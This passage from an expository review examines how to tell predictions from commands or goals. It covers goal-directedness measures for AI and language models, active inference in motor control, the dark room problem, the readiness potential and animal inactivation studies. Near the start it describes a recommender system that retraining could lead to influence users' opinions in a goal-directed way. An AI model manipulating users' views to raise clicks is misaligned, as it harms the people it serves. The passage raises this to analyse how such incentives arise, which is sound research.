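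These objections rule out a single verdict that holds for every description of a system. The verdict still isn't arbitrary, because once two modellers agree on the variables and on how the mouse may learn, an experiment can settle whether it turns left on the new ice.

For trained systems, the most important choice is whether to count retraining as adaptation. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its user. An earlier analysis judged this design safe because the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which a diagram of the finished system wouldn't show.

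Fixed weights don't guarantee a fixed policy. Ortega and colleagues describe how training a system with memory on many tasks lets it adapt to a new task without changing its weights. A fair test of such a system has to give it enough experience in the changed environment to detect the change.

### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with a score for how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In their simpler version of the example, without ice, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. The score is the average log probability that the best goal-based model assigns to the mouse's moves (−0.50) minus the average log probability under random guessing (−0.69). A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and one that always avoids it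 both score 0.69.

A system scores zero for pursuing anything it can't affect, so a forecaster with no influence on rain scores zero for pursuing rain, however accurate its forecasts are. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score for pursuing its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. Their score covers behaviour only in the conditions observed, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test changes those conditions.

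Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger, and it would take the same path through the maze in each case. Replacing the cheese with bread would distinguish some of these goals, but finer distinctions would always remain. This is a serious problem for identifying a system's exact goal, but less of one for deciding whether the system responds to the effects of its outputs at all.

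Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a model's pursuit of a goal from its ability to reach it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. The models, all from early 2025 or earlier, often took too few measurements, although most estimated heights reasonably well when that was the whole task. Most fell short of the full score of 1. The formula measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given, so it can't detect a goal that nobody thought to test for.

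*Discovering Agents* treats utility as a variable caused by other variables. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) keeps the earlier paper's mechanism variables but defines utility as a function of the ordinary variables. A mechanism then counts as an agent if it responds rationally to some such function.

### From whole systems to single signals

A modeller could apply Kenton and colleagues' definition to one signal inside a network, but the test would then be much worse at separating predictions from commands. Suppose a signal forecasts rain and later layers use it to recommend an umbrella. If an experimenter reversed the way those layers read the signal, held them fixed and continued training, the signal would probably reverse too, because that would lower the network's error. It would then count as a decision that serves the training score, and so would almost any other signal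 the network uses, whether forecast or command. Steering can show that a signal in a finished network has an effect, but not that training shaped the signal because of that effect.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both the behaviour of a whole system and its internal signals. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. The model usually did well, and rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. After the model had reasoned about the grid, a probe could read its next move from its hidden states 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

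The researchers also replaced hidden states with ones from a grid where the goal or the model's own position was different. Replacing a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced all layers together, either at the positions that described the grid or at the position just before the answer. These experiments were preliminary, and Arghal and colleagues leave open which of the decodable signals, if any, cause the model's moves.

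## The theory that motor commands are predictions

Neuroscientists have traditionally described the signals that run from the motor cortex to the spinal cord as commands. Karl Friston and other supporters of *active inference* describe them as predictions, because in their theory movement and perception both reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensation.

### Moving by predicting

Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, base their argument on the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the thigh muscle stretches suddenly. Receptors in the muscle signal the stretch to the spinal cord, motor neurons there fire, and the muscle shortens until the receptors return to their earlier state.

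According to the theory, the brain uses the same loop to move the leg. The cortex sends the spinal cord a prediction of the *proprioceptive* sensations (those of the body's own position and movement) that the movement would produce. The spinal cord compares this prediction with the sensations that are actually arriving. The difference, called a prediction error, makes the motor neurons contract the muscle until the sensations match the prediction.

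According to the same theory, visual prediction errors travel up to the cortex and correct the prediction, whereas in movement the reflex makes the prediction come true. *Active inference and speech motor control* applies both ideas to speech. The prediction of sensory signals from the speaker's muscles stays unchanged and drives the movement, while the prediction of the sound can change to fit what the speaker hears.

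In the main rival theory, optimal control, the brain does send commands down the spinal cord. To reach for a cup, it needs an *inverse model*, which works backwards from the desired result to the muscle commands that would produce it. A copy of the commands then goes to a *forward model*, which predicts the resulting sensations. The brain needs these predictions because real feedback arrives too late to guide a fast movement. Many different commands would bring the hand to the cup, so the brain chooses the ones that minimise some quantity, such as effort or error.

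Active inference needs only a forward model. The cortex predicts what a reach would feel like, and the spinal cord turns that prediction into muscle contractions. This last step is almost trivial, because contracting a muscle changes the signal from the stretch receptors inside it. Active inference also replaces the cost function with a prior belief about the path of the movement. Optimal control uses predictions too, since its forward model forecasts sensations, but the two theories disagree about whether the signal sent down the spinal cord is a prediction or a command.

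### What the anatomy can show

Adams and colleagues compare the wiring of the motor and visual systems to judge whether motor commands are predictions. Their theory already holds that descending connections in the visual system carry predictions. If descending motor connections do too, they should resemble the descending visual ones. If they carry commands instead, they should look more like the ascending visual connections, which strongly drive the cells they reach.

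Ascending visual connections mostly start in the upper layers of the cortex and end in narrow patches, while descending ones mostly start in the deep layers and spread widely. In monkeys, a typical ascending fibre ended in one to three clusters, each about a quarter of a millimetre across. About a tenth of the descending fibres spread over several millimetres, and none of the ascending ones did.

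Motor connections most resemble the visual pattern in how widely they spread. A single fibre from the cortex can reach motor neurons that serve several nerves in the arm. The sensory input to the motor cortex is much more focused. Of 152 neurons there that responded when experimenters moved a monkey's forelimb, 110 responded to movement of only one joint.

The chemistry also fits the theory. NMDA receptors open fully only when the receiving cell is already excited, so they suit signals whose effect depends on context. A drug that blocks these receptors affected 10% of the motor cortex neurons that responded to stimulation of a sensory area, and about 55% of those that responded to stimulation of a higher motor area.

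The cortical layers fit the theory less well. Ascending and descending motor connections both start largely in layer 3, which breaks the rule from vision. Adams and colleagues reply that ascending connections still have a higher ratio of upper-layer to deep-layer cells than descending ones, at least between areas that are far apart in the hierarchy. One study found no clear difference in this ratio for connections between neighbouring motor areas. Adams and colleagues also concede that the evidence on where the connections end comes from "an uncomfortably small number of reports".

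Proponents of the theory also cite experiments that stimulate the motor cortex directly. Stimulating the same point can activate a monkey's biceps or its triceps, depending on how far the arm is bent. Half a second of stimulation can bring the arm to the same place from different starting positions. Critics object that such long stimulation is unnatural and may override the cortex's normal activity. But if the result holds, the signal specifies where the arm should end up, because the muscle forces needed to get there differ with the starting position.

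A thermostat setting has the same property, since the heat needed to reach it varies with the weather. Adams and colleagues discuss a closely related theory, threshold control, in which the brain sets the muscle length at which the stretch reflex begins to act. The muscle forces again depend on context, but the descending signal doesn't predict anything. So the anatomy and the stimulation experiments count against the idea that commands are fixed instructions to each muscle, but they don't show that the commands are predictions. *Reflections on agranular architecture* suggests calling the descending signals "intentions", because they leave the exact forces to the spinal reflexes.

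### One joint in equations

The theory's mathematics makes it easier to see what kind of signal this is. Take a single elbow. Let s be its sensed angle, μ (mu) the brain's belief about the angle, and η (eta) the prior, the angle the brain expects before it consults the senses. For this simple case, the quantity that the brain reduces is

F = ½π_s(s − μ)² + ½π_p(μ − η)².

F is the *free energy*, a statistical measure that puts an upper limit on how surprising the sensory data are. Here it amounts to two squared errors, each multiplied by a weight. The weights π_s and π_p are *precisions*, or inverse variances, so a more reliable signal gets a higher weight.

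The belief and the arm both change in whichever direction lowers F:

rate of change of μ ∝ π_s(s − μ) + π_p(η − μ)

rate of change of s ∝ π_s(μ − s).

The first line pulls the belief towards both the sensed angle and the prior. The second moves the arm towards the belief.

Suppose the arm is at 0°, the prior is 30°, and someone clamps the arm in place. Only the belief can change, and it settles where the two pulls balance:

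μ = (π_s s + π_p η) / (π_s + π_p).

If the senses have a precision of 9 and the prior a precision of 1, μ = (9 × 0 + 1 × 30) / 10 = 3°, so the brain's estimate stays close to the sensory evidence that the arm hasn't moved. With the precisions swapped, μ = 27°, and the brain mostly disregards that evidence.

If the arm is free to move and carries no load, and η stays at 30°, the weights don't affect where the arm ends up. The arm moves towards the belief, which lets the belief move closer to the prior, and this continues until all three are at 30° and F is zero.

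The result changes if the brain can also revise η in the direction that lowers F. F is then zero at any angle shared by the arm, the belief and η. If the arm and the belief start at 0°, η starts at 30°, and all three adjust equally readily, their changes sum to zero. Their total therefore stays at 30°, and they meet at 10°. If η adjusts only a hundredth as readily as the others, they meet at about 29.4°.

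| | π_s = 9, π_p = 1 | π_s = 1, π_p = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm clamped at 0°, η fixed | belief 3° | belief 27° |
| Arm free, η fixed at 30° | arm 30° | arm 30° |
| Arm free, η adjusts as readily as the rest | arm 10° | arm 10° |
| Arm free, η adjusts a hundredth as readily | arm about 29.4° | arm about 29.4° |

The formula for F treats η as an expectation, but η acts as a command, only because the calculation never revises it. It passes both of the tests for a thermostat setting. If we force η to 40°, the arm goes to 40°, and if we push the arm back to 10° and let go, it returns to η. An ordinary prediction would fall when the arm was clamped, since a clamped arm isn't going to reach 30°. Adams and colleagues themselves describe the goal in the motor cortex as "relatively resistant to change", except in its details or when something violates expectations. η also meets Shea's criterion for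 a goal state, which is that only action can remove the error.

The belief μ is harder to classify because it follows the evidence when someone clamps the arm but pulls the arm along when the arm is free. *Active inference unifies intentional and conflict-resolution imperatives of motor control* shows in simulation how such an estimate can act as a control signal even when nothing in the system has the movement as its goal. When vision and felt position gave different locations for the arm, the attempt to reconcile them could move it. During such movements, the simulated agent could infer that its velocity was zero, whereas it inferred its velocity correctly during intentional ones.

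### Does acting require a false belief?

If the brain moves an arm by predicting that the arm is moving, evidence that the arm is still should correct the prediction before the arm moves. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, finds a similar difficulty in William James's ideomotor theory. James thought that the idea of a movement's sensory effects leads directly to the movement, but people can imagine raising an arm without raising it, so the idea can't be enough to cause the movement.

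In active inference, movement depends on *sensory attenuation*. When someone intends to reach for a pencil, the brain lowers the precision of the sensory errors that arise because the hand is still. The prediction of movement then lasts long enough for the reflexes to carry it out. If the precision stays high, the sensory evidence corrects the prediction and the hand doesn't move.

Wiese concludes that if the theory is right, every action depends on a misrepresentation, in which the brain treats reliable signals from the hand as unreliable. Wiese compares this to other errors that might be useful, such as parents' inflated opinions of their children. On this theory, movement couldn't begin without the error about precision, so the error isn't a lucky accident or a side effect.

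In support, Wiese cites experiments on self-produced sensations. People find it hard to tickle themselves, and when they reproduce a push on their finger by pressing on it themselves, they tend to press too hard. We would expect this if the brain turned down the sensations, but also if a forward model predicted and subtracted them, as optimal control allows. The experiments therefore don't show that attenuation starts a movement.

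The elbow equations give a further reason for doubt. The arm reached 30° even when the senses had nine times the precision of the prior, because η couldn't be revised. Reducing π_s everywhere also doesn't strengthen the initial push on the arm, which is proportional to π_s(μ − s). For the clamped arm, π_s(μ − s) is 9 × 3 = 27 with precise senses and 1 × 27 = 27 with imprecise ones.

Attenuation helps only if the brain reduces the weight of the evidence that reaches the belief and leaves the reflex at full strength. The theory allows this because Adams and colleagues weight errors in the spinal cord and errors in the brain separately. If the reflex keeps a weight of 9 in both cases, the push rises from 27 to 9 × 27 = 243. The movement then starts much more forcefully, but the arm would have reached the same position anyway with a fixed η.

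Whether movement requires a *false* belief depends on how one interprets the signals. While the arm is at 0°, a signal of 30° is false if it describes the arm's position, but not if it sets a target. Similarly, a low precision is a mistake if it represents how reliable the senses are, but only a setting if it controls their influence. The odd requirement of a falsehood for every movement could equally be a discovery about the brain or a sign that "belief" is the wrong word for these states.

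Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, keeps the wider framework of *predictive processing*, which explains the mind in terms of reducing prediction error, but gives up active inference. In active inference, the brain creates an error by predicting a sensation it isn't getting, then moves the body to cancel that error. In Vance's alternative, action prevents errors from arising. A prediction can then be about the sensations that will follow a movement, and it doesn't have to be false at the start. But something else has to start the movement, so such a theory still needs a control signal.

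### The dark room

Supporters of the theory want it to explain not only simple movements, such as setting an elbow angle, but also why animals eat, explore and choose. Critics respond with the *dark room problem*. An animal that wanted only to avoid prediction errors could go into a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and never be wrong again, but animals don't do this.

The usual reply is that animals have built-in expectations of being fed, watered and at the right temperature. An animal in the dark room gets hungry, which contradicts its expectation of a full stomach, and it can remove the error only by leaving to find food. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this the optimistic version of predictive processing, which reduces desires to beliefs that are hard to revise.

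The reply works in the same way that a fixed η moves the elbow. For the animal to leave the room, its expectation of a full stomach must not give way to the evidence of an empty one. Junker and colleagues report an objection to this from the philosopher Colin Klein. Suppose an animal predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To drive action, this prediction has to survive long periods of thirst without water, which are evidence against it. But if the animal learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. A built-in exception for contaminated water would not be enough, because every other circumstance that matters would need its own exception, and nobody thinks animals are born with such a list. An animal whose desires are separate from its predictions can keep its beliefs about the water supply and stop wanting that water.

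In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) describe the problem in terms of precision, or how much weight a prediction gets. Giving a prediction more weight means giving the evidence against it less, so a prediction strong enough to act as a desire can't also respond to evidence as a belief should. A single state can't represent both where my hand is now and where I want it to be, such as around a mug. Yet people keep track of their movements while making them, and they correct a visually guided reach midway if something unexpectedly disturbs it.

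This objection is strong against a theory with one state and weaker against the elbow model, which has two. With precise senses, the model's belief about the clamped elbow was close to the truth, at 3°, while η remained at 30°. But the model avoids the problem because sensory evidence cannot change η, and Yon and colleagues want to keep this kind of separation. They accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and deny only that every level could do without the distinction.

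They also cite addiction, in which people can feel compelled to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy. A defender of the optimistic version could reply that these people make two different predictions, a confident one that they will take the drug and another that it will feel bad. Someone who craves a drug while knowing that they won't get any would be a better counterexample, because the craving and the prediction are about the same event.

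Clark accepts that a single construct plays the roles of belief and desire, and argues in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that this gives a richer picture of choice. On this account, desires are webs of prior beliefs, and some of the predictions they shape can bring about actions. As Junker and colleagues explain Clark's view, the brain predicts what it would observe if it acted in a certain way, and the precision of that prediction determines how strongly it motivates. Predictions can also differ in how far ahead they look, so the theory can appeal to more than a stubborn expectation of a full stomach.

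The theory then has to explain what raises the precision of "I am about to eat" when eating would be good for the animal and lowers it when it wouldn't. Junker and colleagues object that if the animal adjusts precision as it sees fit, the theory has reintroduced desire without naming it. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* proposes that affect, meaning roughly feeling and mood, shifts precision as the situation changes. Krupnik (2025) takes a similar view in *Born to act*, considering the division between belief and desire unnecessary and treating desire as a chain of inferences that starts from the person's general emotional state and ends with the precision of particular courses of action.

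These proposals answer the worry about a little agent inside the agent, but they do less to show that everything is a belief. If affect makes a prediction precise because the outcome matters to the animal, rather than because the evidence supports the prediction, then the brain tracks value separately from probability. Defenders can call that inference too, but it isn't inference about what will happen.

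### Preferences as a probability distribution

Newer models handle choices differently. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* distinguishes the free energy described so far, which measures how well a model fits past observations, from *expected free energy*, which scores possible courses of action. An agent works out what each course of action, or policy, would probably lead to, and favours the ones with the lowest scores. Junker and colleagues divide the score into two parts:

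expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk.

A policy has low ambiguity if it is expected to produce informative observations. It has low risk if its likely outcomes resemble the agent's preferred ones. The agent's preferences are a probability distribution over outcomes. According to *Hierarchical Active Inference*, the value of an outcome equals the logarithm of its prior probability, so the theory needs no separate quantity for value.

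Suppose an agent's prior gives seeing red a probability of 0.9 and seeing blue 0.1. Going right always leads to red and going left always leads to blue, so there is no ambiguity. When a policy's outcome is certain, its risk is minus the logarithm of that outcome's prior probability, which is 0.11 for right and 2.30 for left. If the agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e^(−score), as these models commonly do, it goes right 90% of the time.

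These numbers look like forecasts, but the agent doesn't revise them when its observations contradict them. Junker and colleagues imagine a similar agent that prefers red but finds only blue as it explores its world. In the standard models, separate tables hold what the agent expects to observe in each place, how its actions change where it is, and which outcomes it prefers. The first table changes until the agent correctly expects blue everywhere, but its preference for red stays the same, whereas a forecast of red would have fallen.

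So this version includes desires under another name, and Junker and colleagues call it the preference version to distinguish it from the optimistic one. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), who work within the active inference research programme, reach a compatible conclusion in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They think active inference models of motor control don't need desires, but models of decisions do have them, because some terms in those models represent what the agent wants and how strongly. They simulated agents that left a dark room for different reasons, and distinguish a drive for information from a drive for reward. An agent driven by information can leave without expecting food, because it learns nothing by staying in the dark.

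*Active Inference* (2026) proposes using the theory to characterise agency in AI systems and says explicitly that it preserves the traditional division between beliefs and desires. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) calls the agent's prior a "desired distribution" and describes what goes wrong if an agent assumes that the desired outcome will occur and infers its actions from that. Someone who assumed they would win the lottery would conclude that they should buy a ticket, because the inference takes account of how desirable winning is but ignores how unlikely it is. Active inference does not assume the outcome and tries to avoid this error, but the paper traces several of the theory's difficulties to the way it does so.

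One could try to turn the preferences back into beliefs by letting the agent learn them from experience. Junker and colleagues describe simulations in which Sajid and others did this, and the agents came to prefer the outcomes they observed most often. Agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it must be the favourite, and keeps ordering it. Preferences that follow what the agent observes are of little use for deciding what should happen. If the theory avoids this problem by giving preferences their own learning rule, it explains more, but its proponents can no longer claim that the mind contains only beliefs.

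### How far the dispute is about words

Some of the disagreement is about wording. *Predictive coding and motor control* quotes Clark's comment on Friston's claim that predictions have replaced motor commands. Clark would rather say that predictions *implement* the commands, and no recording from a neuron could decide between the two descriptions. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the piece, doesn't exactly disagree with the predictive description, but prefers to spell out the algorithm, in which one neural code is linked to both predicted sensations and motor output. This description lets experimenters ask what each link does without first agreeing on a name for the code.

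The same goes for η. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that title, quotes the book's example of a driver who keeps a car at 90 miles an hour through wind and hills. The textbook calls this speed the driver's "reference or desired velocity", which an engineer would call a setpoint. If a prediction has to change when the evidence changes, a fixed η isn't a prediction, even though it represents a future sensation.

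Other parts of the theory concern the brain or behaviour. Active inference and optimal control differ on whether the cortex or the spinal cord turns a desired movement into muscle commands, and the movements of people who get no sensation from a limb are relevant evidence. Writing preferences as probabilities can also change what an agent does. The agent whose prior was 0.9 for red assigns a risk of zero to a policy that produces red 90% of the time, because the outcomes match the prior exactly, and a risk of 0.11 to a policy that always produces red. An agent that simply received more reward for red would choose the policy that always produces it.

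Whether a brain uses one state or two for what it expects and what it wants is also an empirical question, and Klein's example of a thirsty animal suggests a way to test it. When an animal spends some hours in a place where it has learned there is no water, its evidence that it won't drink gets stronger while its need for water grows. A signal that predicts drinking should then fall, while a signal that represents the desire to drink should persist or rise. A single signal that represented both could not fall while also persisting or rising.

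## Brain experiments on signals that come before an action

In the test proposed for the thirsty animal, a forecast and a desire should change in opposite directions. Most experiments on action lack this contrast. They start with a signal that changes shortly before a person or animal moves, and researchers then have to find out whether the signal forecasts the movement, helps cause it or only accompanies it.

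### The readiness potential

Electrodes on the scalp pick up the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage that can begin a second or more before people move voluntarily. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) compared its onset with the moment people became aware of wanting to move.

Participants watched a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. They flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first wanted to move. A single trial's voltage is too noisy to interpret, so the researchers aligned 40 trials to the moment the muscle became active and averaged them.

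When participants reported no planning ahead, the readiness potential began on average 535 milliseconds before the muscle activity, and the wish to move came 192 milliseconds before it. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can start a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

The reported times were not exact. Participants reported feeling a faint pulse on the skin 47 milliseconds too early on average, and they reported moving 86 milliseconds before the muscle became active. These errors are too small to explain the gap of about 340 milliseconds between the potential and the reported urge, so the result counts against the idea that the conscious urge comes first. It doesn't show that the potential is a command, because a forecast or a by-product could also precede the urge.

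Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explain the slow rise without any early command. In their model, a movement starts when a level of activity, x, crosses a threshold. At each small step in time,

change in x = (urgency − leak × x) × time step + random noise.

Urgency is a weak, constant push that comes from the instruction to move at some point. The leak pulls x back down, so x hovers below the threshold until a random fluctuation carries it over.

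The rise comes from averaging backwards from the movement. Suppose someone flips a fair coin repeatedly, stepping up for heads and down for tails. The step that first reaches a given height above the start is always a step up, so averaging many such walks backwards from that moment shows a climb. In the model, x also depends on its own recent values, which makes the climb longer and smoother. Schurger (2018) studied a version in which the noise itself is correlated over time, as noise in the brain is, in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*.

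Schurger and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the model's average closely matched the shape of the readiness potential from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96).

The researchers also tested a new prediction by interrupting people with a click at random times and asking them to press a button as fast as possible. If activity fluctuates all the time, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. The voltage in the half second before the click was more negative, as it is in the readiness potential, for fast responses than for slow ones. People couldn't have been preparing for a click they couldn't predict, and the researchers excluded the 4% of trials in which someone was about to move anyway. Fast responses also came no later in the trial than slow ones, so readiness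 that grew with waiting doesn't explain the difference.

In this model the fluctuations still help to cause the movement, and pushing x up from outside should make the person move sooner. But the start of the slow rise is not a decision to move. A similar rise could fade without a movement, and Libet's averages would not include it because they cover only trials that ended in a movement. The averages show how the voltage behaves before a movement, but not how often a movement follows such a voltage, which a forecaster needs to know. Schurger and colleagues suggest that this is one reason devices that try to detect an intention to move from slow voltage changes have had limited success.

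Schurger and colleagues' model puts the brain's commitment to move about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge to move. They say their results show how the readiness potential could arise but don't prove that it arises this way. *Probing for intentions* (2025) reports that the early part of the potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, and describes its role in starting actions as still contested.

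### Silencing areas that track a choice

In animal experiments, researchers can switch off part of the brain. For *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained two monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and answer by looking at one of two targets. They studied the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose activity builds up as the monkey gathers evidence for a choice.

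*Choice probability* measures how closely a neuron's firing tracks the choice. For two trials with the same stimulus but different choices, it is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial with the choice it favours, so 0.5 means no relationship. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by only 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. LIP therefore mattered much less to the choice, even though its activity tracked the choice more closely. One explanation is that the choice affects the neurons rather than the reverse, and *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* warns that choice probabilities can come from such top-down signals.

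The drug did have an effect in LIP. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues found no change in the monkeys' performance within or across sessions that would suggest other areas were taking over, and silencing LIP still made no clear difference when both targets were on the affected side.

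The main reply came from Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and analysed the first hundred trials separately. All four of their monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone after 500, although the neurons stayed silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. At the end of a session, two of the monkeys had recovered on the main task but still neglected treats on the affected side, so the compensation was specific to the task.

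Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz's injections missed many of the relevant neurons, so the rest could compensate quickly. They also suggest that Katz's conspicuous moving pattern gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time. The second explanation is weaker because Katz and colleagues also found no disruption with the moving dots used in earlier experiments.

The newer results show that LIP can influence a choice, but not that it weighs the evidence. Silencing it in one hemisphere mainly shifted choices to one side, and the effect on sensitivity varied between monkeys. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the LIP in the other hemisphere was still working and represents evidence for both options, so silencing one side should produce a bias even if LIP does accumulate evidence.

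In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) separated several choice-related signals at the same recording sites. They measured local field potentials, the combined electrical activity around an electrode, in the visual areas MT and V4. These potentials persist when muscimol stops the local neurons from firing, partly because signals still arrive from elsewhere.

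Before the injection silenced the neurons, both fast activity (70–150 cycles per second) and slower activity (30–70 cycles per second) were related to the monkey's choice, with choice probabilities of 0.521 and 0.526. Afterwards, the choice probability fell to 0.501 for fast activity but was still 0.521 for slower activity. The silenced neurons could no longer pass anything on, so the remaining slow signal could not have been affecting the choice through them. The loss of the fast signal is weaker evidence that it does affect the choice. Fast activity closely follows local firing, so silencing those neurons would have removed the signal even if it were only correlated with the choice.

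### Futures the animal may not choose

Some signals before an action represent several possible futures. The hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, contains neurons that each fire when a rat is in a particular place. Researchers can estimate which place the hippocampus represents at a given moment by combining the activity of many such neurons. In 2007 Johnson and Redish reported that while rats were choosing between two paths in a maze, the represented place moved ahead of the rat, down one path and then the other.

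A sweep down the left path is better described as a conditional forecast of where the rat would be if it went left. It can't be a simple forecast that the rat will go left, or a simple command to do so, because a sweep down the right path follows and the two would conflict.

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that hippocampal activity in rats alternated between representing two upcoming paths at 8 cycles per second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation did not appear to directly control which path the rats took, but it became stronger as they approached the choice. The alternation could still matter to the choice, because a rat that compares both paths before choosing needs a representation of each, whichever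 one it takes.

The hippocampus also contains information about the rat's actual choice. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2021) reports that slower patterns in both areas predicted the coming choice better than chance, even on the stretch of track that the two routes share. A signal about the future in the hippocampus could therefore be about what the rat will do or about what it could do.

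A study of monkeys found similar brain activity whether or not the animals moved. In the "1-2-3-Go" task designed by the neuroscientist Mehrdad Jazayeri and colleagues, a monkey saw three flashes separated by equal intervals and had to move its eyes when a fourth flash would have come. The interval varied across trials from 600 to 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers recorded from the dorsomedial frontal cortex, an area they had previously linked to the timing of movements.

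Between the second and third flashes, activity ran faster for short intervals and slower for long ones, as it did after the third flash while the monkey was preparing to move. If the monkey only measured time until the third flash and then planned its movement, the earlier activity should have run at the same speed whatever the interval. MIT News' *Controlling our internal world* describes the activity between the flashes as resembling the controller's but not being associated with a response. Jazayeri and colleagues interpret it as a simulated movement plan that the brain uses to predict the next flash.

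The simulated plan changes in response to evidence, as a prediction should. When one interval was 50 milliseconds longer than the other, the monkeys moved later, and their neural activity changed speed after each flash in line with their estimate of the interval. Very similar activity after the third flash ended in an eye movement, so the form of the activity doesn't show whether it is a forecast or a command. That depends on whether the rest of the brain acts on it, and the recordings don't identify what determines this. Jazayeri and colleagues expect disturbing the activity just before a flash to cause specific errors in the next estimate, which would show that the brain uses the forecast.

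Later recordings from the same area are another reason not to treat its activity as a simple instruction to move. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025), monkeys followed a moving ball after it disappeared from view and tried to intercept it. The activity of individual neurons was not strongly related to the point of interception.

### Moving a limb that sends back no sensation

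A limb without sensory feedback is a useful test of active inference, because the spinal cord has nothing to compare with the brain's prediction.

In the 1970s Polit and Bizzi trained monkeys to point a forearm at a light without seeing the arm, then cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from it. The monkeys could still point at the light, even when a motor pushed the forearm to a new position just before they began to move it.

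*Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* describes a patient, IW, who lost the senses of movement, position, pressure and light touch below the neck at 19, after a viral infection. His motor nerves still worked, but at first he couldn't move in any controlled way. He later learned to move by watching his limbs, imagining where they should be and planning every action in advance. Even a head cold could keep him in bed, because he couldn't move without concentrating.

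IW's initial loss of control doesn't favour either active inference or optimal control, since both rely on feedback. His recovery is harder to explain with active inference. According to *Active inference and speech motor control*, visual and auditory errors move the body only after the brain translates them into proprioceptive errors, which engage the reflexes. Seeing his arm would therefore not let IW compensate for the missing sensation.

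Defenders can answer that the theory requires a prediction error, not a sensation. The descending prediction would still create an error and contract the muscle, but without returning sensation the reflex wouldn't stop it at the right point. This fits IW's early difficulties. Vision could then help by leading the brain to change its prediction as the arm approached its target. IW's use of imagined feedback also fits the theory's claim that people move by representing the sensations they expect.

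However, this answer gives up an attraction of the theory, which is that the reflex was supposed to spare the brain from having to know how strong a push will bring the arm to a given place. In the elbow model, the push on the arm shrank as the sensed angle approached the believed one. If the sensed angle no longer changes as the arm moves, the push depends only on the signal from the brain, so the brain has to know how strong to make it. Polit and Bizzi's monkeys seem to have had this knowledge, because they could neither see nor feel the arm.

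IW's case also raises the question of whether the signal is a prediction. He was 43 at the time of the experiments and had not sensed the position of his limbs for 24 years. A prediction of that sensation should have disappeared long before then. If the brain never revises the prediction, the prediction works like the fixed η in the elbow model, which was effectively a command. If IW predicts what he will *see*, the theory still needs an explanation of how a visual prediction contracts a muscle.

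### One signal with two destinations

In optimal control, the copy of a motor command that goes to the forward model is called an *efference copy*. If you gently press the side of one eye through the lid, the scene seems to move. It stays still when your eye muscles turn the eye, because the brain can use the efference copy to allow for the movement it commanded.

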